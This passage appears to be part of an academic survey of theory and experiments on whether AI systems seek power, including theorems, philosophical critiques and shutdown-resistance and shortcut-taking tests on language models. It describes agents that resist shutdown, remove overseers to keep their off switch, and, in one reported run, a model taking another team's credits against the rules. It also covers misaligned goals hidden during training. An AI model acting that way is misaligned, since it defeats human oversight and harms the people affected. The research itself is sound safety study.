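Turner and colleagues acknowledged that they did not yet understand when agents that seek POWER would disempower others. Jacob Stavrianos and Turner, writing as midco and TurnTrout (2021), made an early attempt to fill this gap in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*. They define a player's POWER as the best reward it could get, averaged over its possible goals, given what the other players are doing. In games where the players' rewards always add up to the same constant, the players' POWER adds up to at least that constant, and equals it only when every player is already responding as well as possible to the others.

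The box collector and the opposite agent fit this theorem if moving carries no penalty, because their rewards then add up to zero. Suppose there are three boxes, the collector plans to ignore the off switch, and the opposite agent plans to stand still. The collector can earn 300 against a rival that stands still. The opposite agent can earn 0 against a collector that ignores the switch, provided it can reach the switch before the first delivery, so their POWER adds up to 300. Once both respond as well as they can, the total must fall to zero. If the collector reaches the switch first, its POWER is 300 and its rival's is −300. If the opposite agent gets there first, both have 0.

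As players improve, they stop making mistakes that the other can exploit, and one can gain only if the other loses. The result supports Armstrong's picture of a race for the remotes, but only for goals that are exactly opposed. The theorem does not cover the box collector and the one-box agent, because both want the first box delivered. Stavrianos suspected that players with identical goals would each have as much POWER as possible.

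Experiments give some idea of what happens in between. *Summary of the sequence*, which found that agents with unrelated goals tend to compete, also maps POWER across mazes. A short-sighted agent has about as much POWER at one junction as at another, while a far-sighted agent's POWER is concentrated in a few squares near the centre, and several such agents might well compete for them. In one experiment, an agent valued being able to trap the other agent in a dead-end corridor by standing at the entrance, but it preferred to keep its own freedom of movement, which it would have lost by standing there.

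In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put an assistant, its user and a bystander on grids with movable boxes that can block the way. They trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, which is roughly how much the user's actions influence what happens later. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the grids, compared with when a reference assistant was present. Their theorem shows that the bystander loses empowerment overall if the assistant chooses actions that help the user and hurt the bystander often enough for the losses to outweigh any gains from its other actions. This is close to being true by definition, so the experiments are more informative. The experiments also show that the harm depends heavily on the assistant's objective and does not always increase with its capability. However,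 every assistant tested has a goal that concerns the user's influence, so the results do not show that agents with arbitrary goals would take power from bystanders.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure each person's power given how the AI system and everyone else behave. Someone who can bring about any one of k outcomes for certain has log₂ k bits of power. An overseer who could secure any of four outcomes would have 2 bits, but would have none if a robot took the remote and that reduced the four outcomes to one. They use the measure to design a goal for AI systems, not to predict what systems with other goals would do. A robot with this goal would normally have a reason to leave the remotes with the overseers, unlike Armstrong's guardian, which keeps people safe but has no objection to taking their remotes.

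## Whether useful power is power that AI systems will pursue

The theorems show that staying switched on and keeping options open would help with most goals, in a particular sense of "most". It doesn't follow that AI systems will seek power. Turner and colleagues' theory covers optimal policies, and they left extending it to learned policies for later work. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for an AI catastrophe needs a much stronger claim than the one people usually defend. He distinguishes three claims.

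- Goal Realization: some things, such as money or survival, would raise an agent's chances of reaching its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom asserts Goal Realization and infers Goal Pursuit from it. Thorstad objects that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He does hope to be paid every month, which is a way of pursuing money that harms nobody. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that AI systems would care so little about everything else that they would find disempowering humanity acceptable.

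Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) gives a different reason to doubt the inference. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many things, but trying to become one would take a lot of time and would probably fail. Even an agent with no scruples has to weigh how useful power would be against the time and effort needed to get it and the chance of failing.

The best reply to the bank example is that Thorstad's scruples are final goals. He already has decent values, and the question is whether AI systems will have them too. Thorstad accepts that AI systems may be misaligned to some degree, but a system that slightly overvalues green tea is not a threat. The dangerous systems are those that put far too little weight on avoiding human disempowerment, or that value some other goal so much that it outweighs this concern.

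Armstrong's grid shows how easily swamping can happen. With three boxes and the rewards and distances used above, the box collector gains 168 points by removing the overseer who holds the off switch, so a 200-point penalty in its utility function for killing someone would be enough to deter it. With 1,000 boxes on a larger grid, at the same distances, it would gain almost 90,000 points, and the penalty would be far too small. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without obliterating its competitors, since it may put at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere. The box collector example suggests that a modest value offers little protection when there is a lot to gain, unless extra boxes become worth less and less or the agent refuses to kill however much it would gain.

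The guardian is a harder case, because it cares only about the overseers' safety and still kills one of them. It has nothing like Thorstad's scruple about robbery. It counts only survivors, so a death it causes is no worse to it than any other. If each overseer would otherwise have a 30 per cent chance of surviving, killing one to save the other gains 0.4 of a life on average, so an aversion to killing worth more than that would stop it. Thorstad's point about competing values therefore holds only if the values take the right form, since a system could disempower people for their own good.

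### Three objections to Turner's theorem

Thorstad first objects that the theorem supports the wrong claim. Reluctance to be shut down would make an AI system harder to stop if it already wanted to disempower humanity, but it doesn't show that the system would want to. An agent with high POWER is well placed to achieve its goals, which could be to benefit humanity or save the whales. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that patient agents would take resources at others' expense.

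This seems right about what the theorem proves. One can reply that if a system prevents people from switching it off, it has already taken some control away from them. Whether it would need to take more depends on the situation. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings by making a suggestion. Each has complete power over the pizza without taking power from the others. If the friends want different toppings and won't give way, one person's power limits another's.

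Thorstad also argues that the danger would be easy to remove. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, Turner's own theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. With 99 resting states outside and 9,900 inside, a patient agent with independent random rewards would choose Dreamland 99 per cent of the time. Either this prediction is good and designers have an easy solution, or it is bad because any sensible system would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict shutdown avoidance too.

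A defender of the theorem can concede that Dreamland wouldn't work and still expect systems to avoid shutdown. The boxes are all outside Dreamland, and the box collector doesn't care which sheep it counts there, so Dreamland is no better for it than being off. The same is true of most goals people would want a machine to have. This is a good reply, but it relies on knowing what kinds of goals people give machines, and the theorem was supposed to hold without that knowledge.

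Thorstad's last objection is that we can learn little about how an agent will behave by shuffling its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would give him a mugger's values, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become a mugger. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of shuffles that favour crime, without making him much more likely to commit one. How far this applies to AI systems depends on how reliably training produces the intended values, which Turner's model does not cover.

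### What random desires favour

Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad attacks, and asks what would follow if a superintelligent agent, "Sia", had random desires. Every way the world could turn out has the same expected value to her, she is equally likely to like each one more or less than expected, and her desires about different outcomes are independent.

In a single choice between two acts, such a Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the acts are, even if one seizes a resource and the other leaves it alone. With three or more acts, she is somewhat more likely to choose one with predictable consequences, at least if her desires follow a bell curve. The value of an act that could lead almost anywhere is an average over many outcomes she likes and dislikes, so such an act is rarely the best or worst option. Gallow sees no reason why this bias towards predictability should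 favour gathering resources. It may even count against self-improvement, since Sia can't be sure what she would do afterwards.

But power is mostly useful later, and a one-off choice leaves no later occasion to use it. Gallow then considers sequences of choices and finds two biases that look more like Bostrom's thesis. Sia tends to keep her present desires. If she can either choose between two prizes with her current desires or adopt new desires that would always pick the first prize, she keeps her current ones two times in three, provided her desires about the possible results are independent and have the same distribution. She also tends to prefer choices that lead to more choices. If someone offers her 100 different prizes, one a day, and she may take only one, she takes the first with a probability of about 1 in 100, by the same arithmetic as for shutdown.

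Gallow denies that a preference for further choices amounts to a preference for survival. Suppose Sia, an agent with random desires, can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette, after which she gets the same choice again if she survives. If she picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play, because many more plans begin with playing. The example works because the safe option leaves her with no further choices. Outside such games, an agent that stays alive today can usually still play roulette tomorrow, so survival and further choices normally go together.

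We can infer little from the same bias about whether Sia would get rid of people. They might threaten her future choices, but they also create choices for her by doing things she has to respond to. Gallow adds that one action can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. For example, someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

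A reader replied online that more control over the future would be valuable under the vast majority of random utility functions, so most agents would gather power early and use it later. Gallow was "not at all confident" about what random desires would favour in that case.

### When power predicts a choice

Tarsney wrote partly in response to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He defines a random agent as one that maximises expected utility, with a utility function drawn at random in a way that treats all outcomes alike and rules none out. He assumes the agent isn't indifferent to everything. A "lottery" assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and an agent's power depends on which lotteries it can bring about. Tarsney compares two positions, A and B, in four ways.

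| What position A offers | Random agent's choice between A and B |
|---|---|
| Every lottery that B offers, and more | More likely A |
| Every lottery that B offers, with room to go further in every direction | Almost certainly A |
| Every lottery that B offers after a relabelling of outcomes, and more | A at least as likely as B |
| Every lottery that B offers after a relabelling of outcomes, with room to go further in every direction | More likely A |

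Survival usually meets the condition in the top row, as long as a living agent could get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing. Money or energy might meet the stricter condition below it if they help with every goal. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and for those choices perhaps none of the four comparisons applies.

Tarsney proves with an example that no definition of power can avoid this problem completely. An agent chooses between two positions, and there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the first position, because it can rule out the disaster, which would still have a 1/12 chance in the second.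 An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing whether the agent is easy or hard to please.

Tarsney thinks the thesis is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent would find such power attractive, unless it already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up too much to get it. The thesis may be of little use for predicting what agents will do in a world with many powerful agents, where none can hope for anything like absolute power and trying to get it is dangerous.

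Armstrong's grid makes near-absolute power unusually easy to get, since a lone robot can take both remotes in a couple of dozen moves. Adding three rivals gives each robot more reason to seek the remotes but makes it less likely to get them. Armstrong emphasises the first effect and Tarsney the second. The model doesn't include payoffs and probabilities, so it can't be used to determine which effect is larger.

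Tarsney also considers agents that dislike seeking power for its own sake. He suggests that if we know nothing about agents' goals, we should think they are as likely to be attracted to seeking power as averse to it, so the overall tendency towards power would remain. He adds that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. But he doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems are even roughly random, and designers don't choose them at random.

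### Goals that come out of training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to add training to the theory. They call a goal training-compatible if everything the agent did in training was the best choice for achieving that goal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit what it did. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

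Suppose a trained agent enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. The rewards of states it never visited in training can be anything, so shuffling them still gives a training-compatible goal. If a goal favours shutdown, we can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to. The agent can collect the shutdown reward only once but the other reward many times, so after the swap it prefers to carry on. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals that give a clear preference favour avoiding shutdown.

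Krakovna and Kramar state their assumptions. The agent learns a goal, and training picks that goal at random from those compatible with its training. There are finitely many states and actions, rewards are never negative, and the agent is patient. It also can't return from the new situation to any state it visited in training. Tallinn's robot violates the assumption about rewards because it loses a point with each move, so once it has delivered every box, it does better to shut down than to keep moving. The random choice of goal is the most doubtful assumption, because it brings back the counting that Thorstad objects to.

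Turner has come to share much of this doubt. In his 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he says he wrote two papers on counting arguments that he now considers irrelevant. One of his examples is a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems, and nearly all of the functions that fit those 992 get most of the others wrong. Someone counting those functions would expect the network to fail on new problems, but it learned to add. Training strongly favours some solutions over others, so the number of bad goals that fit the training data is very weak evidence of which goal a system will acquire.

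Turner also thinks he was wrong to focus on optimal policies for a reward function. In modern training, a reward mainly controls how strongly the network changes after an action, and the network need not come to pursue the reward. He still considers the theorems informative about systems that do choose actions by their results, such as the number of diamonds produced. He prefers his later work with Tadepalli on retargetable procedures, which is more likely to apply to realistic training.

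*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), by Richard Ngo and colleagues, gives a reason for concern that doesn't depend on a random draw. If a system had a misaligned goal and expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, it would behave well during training. That behaviour would earn high reward, so training would reinforce the misaligned goal behind it. This is a reason not to infer good goals from good behaviour, but the argument assumes that the system already has a misaligned goal and understands its situation.

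Turner's essay explicitly excludes systems that people deliberately train to act as autonomous agents. A commenter asked whether he would see a serious threat if developers trained capable systems on rich tasks for a very long time, rewarding outcomes, until the systems learned to pursue specific outcomes in many different circumstances. The question is more pressing now that developers routinely use reinforcement learning to train models that reason and act.

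Thorstad is more optimistic about language models because they understand instructions well. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to give everyone tumours to speed up research. The refusal is decent evidence that the model understands what people want, but weaker evidence of what a system would do when a forbidden action is the easiest way to finish its task.

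### Tests on language models

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson looked for signs of instrumental goals at 16 points in the training of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model. They gave each version the same 76 tasks, on topics such as shutdown and deception, and had GPT-4o judge whether the answers showed instrumental reasoning. The rate was 25.0 per cent after the model had learned from example answers and 38.2 per cent after training on preferences between answers. It peaked at 46.1 per cent early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then fell to 11.8 per cent in the final version.

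If reinforcement learning steadily produced instrumental goals, the rate should have kept rising, but it fell. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since 13 tasks that drew instrumental answers before reinforcement learning no longer did at the end, and only three changed the other way. The exact rates are less reliable, because a second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of answers at the peak, though on 88 per cent at the end. The researchers also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), so the scores could partly reflect changes in how long the model reasons before it answers. A written answer may also be role-play, since a model can describe how an AI system would resist shutdown without having any tendency to do so.

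Schlatter and colleagues tested whether models resist shutdown. In the experiment, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes it, models working through a series of questions learned that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. Some did, but *Revisiting the shutdown problem* suggests that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. A follow-up analysis by other researchers attributed much of the resistance to ambiguous instructions. A model might keep going because it thinks its job is to finish the questions, without any interest in its own survival.

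Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) designed their experiment in *Instrumental Choices* with these problems in mind. They gave ten models seven realistic office and computing tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running on a tight budget. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules usually prohibited. Each task came in eight versions, and every model attempted each version three times. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent.

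The differences between versions are more informative than the total. In the standard version, models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the official procedure could not succeed, they took the shortcut in 37 runs. When the rules allowed the shortcut, they took it in 17 runs if it helped with the task and in only one if it didn't. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. So usefulness affects what models do, as Goal Pursuit requires. A habit of taking shortcuts would not explain why they took it more often when it helped.

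The models also differed greatly in how often they took shortcuts. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one. In one budget task with the official route blocked, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team's account, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. The credits were equally useful to both models, but GPT-5.5 behaved much like Thorstad outside the bank. This suggests that training can greatly affect whether a system pursues something useful.

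Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs in only 11 runs that a model suspected it was being tested, though others may have suspected this without saying so. They found no direct evidence of coherent planning against the users' interests. In 74 of the 83 cases they could confirm, the model had tried the official procedure first, and in 78 it linked the shortcut to its assigned task in its messages.

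None of these experiments varies the final goal while keeping everything else the same. The seven tasks in *Instrumental Choices* come closest, but each has its own shortcut as well as its own goal. Three of the tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases, and it is hard to tell whether that is because of their goals or their shortcuts. Armstrong's design avoids this problem by putting robots with different goals on the same grid with the same remotes. A similar experiment with language models would test convergence more directly.
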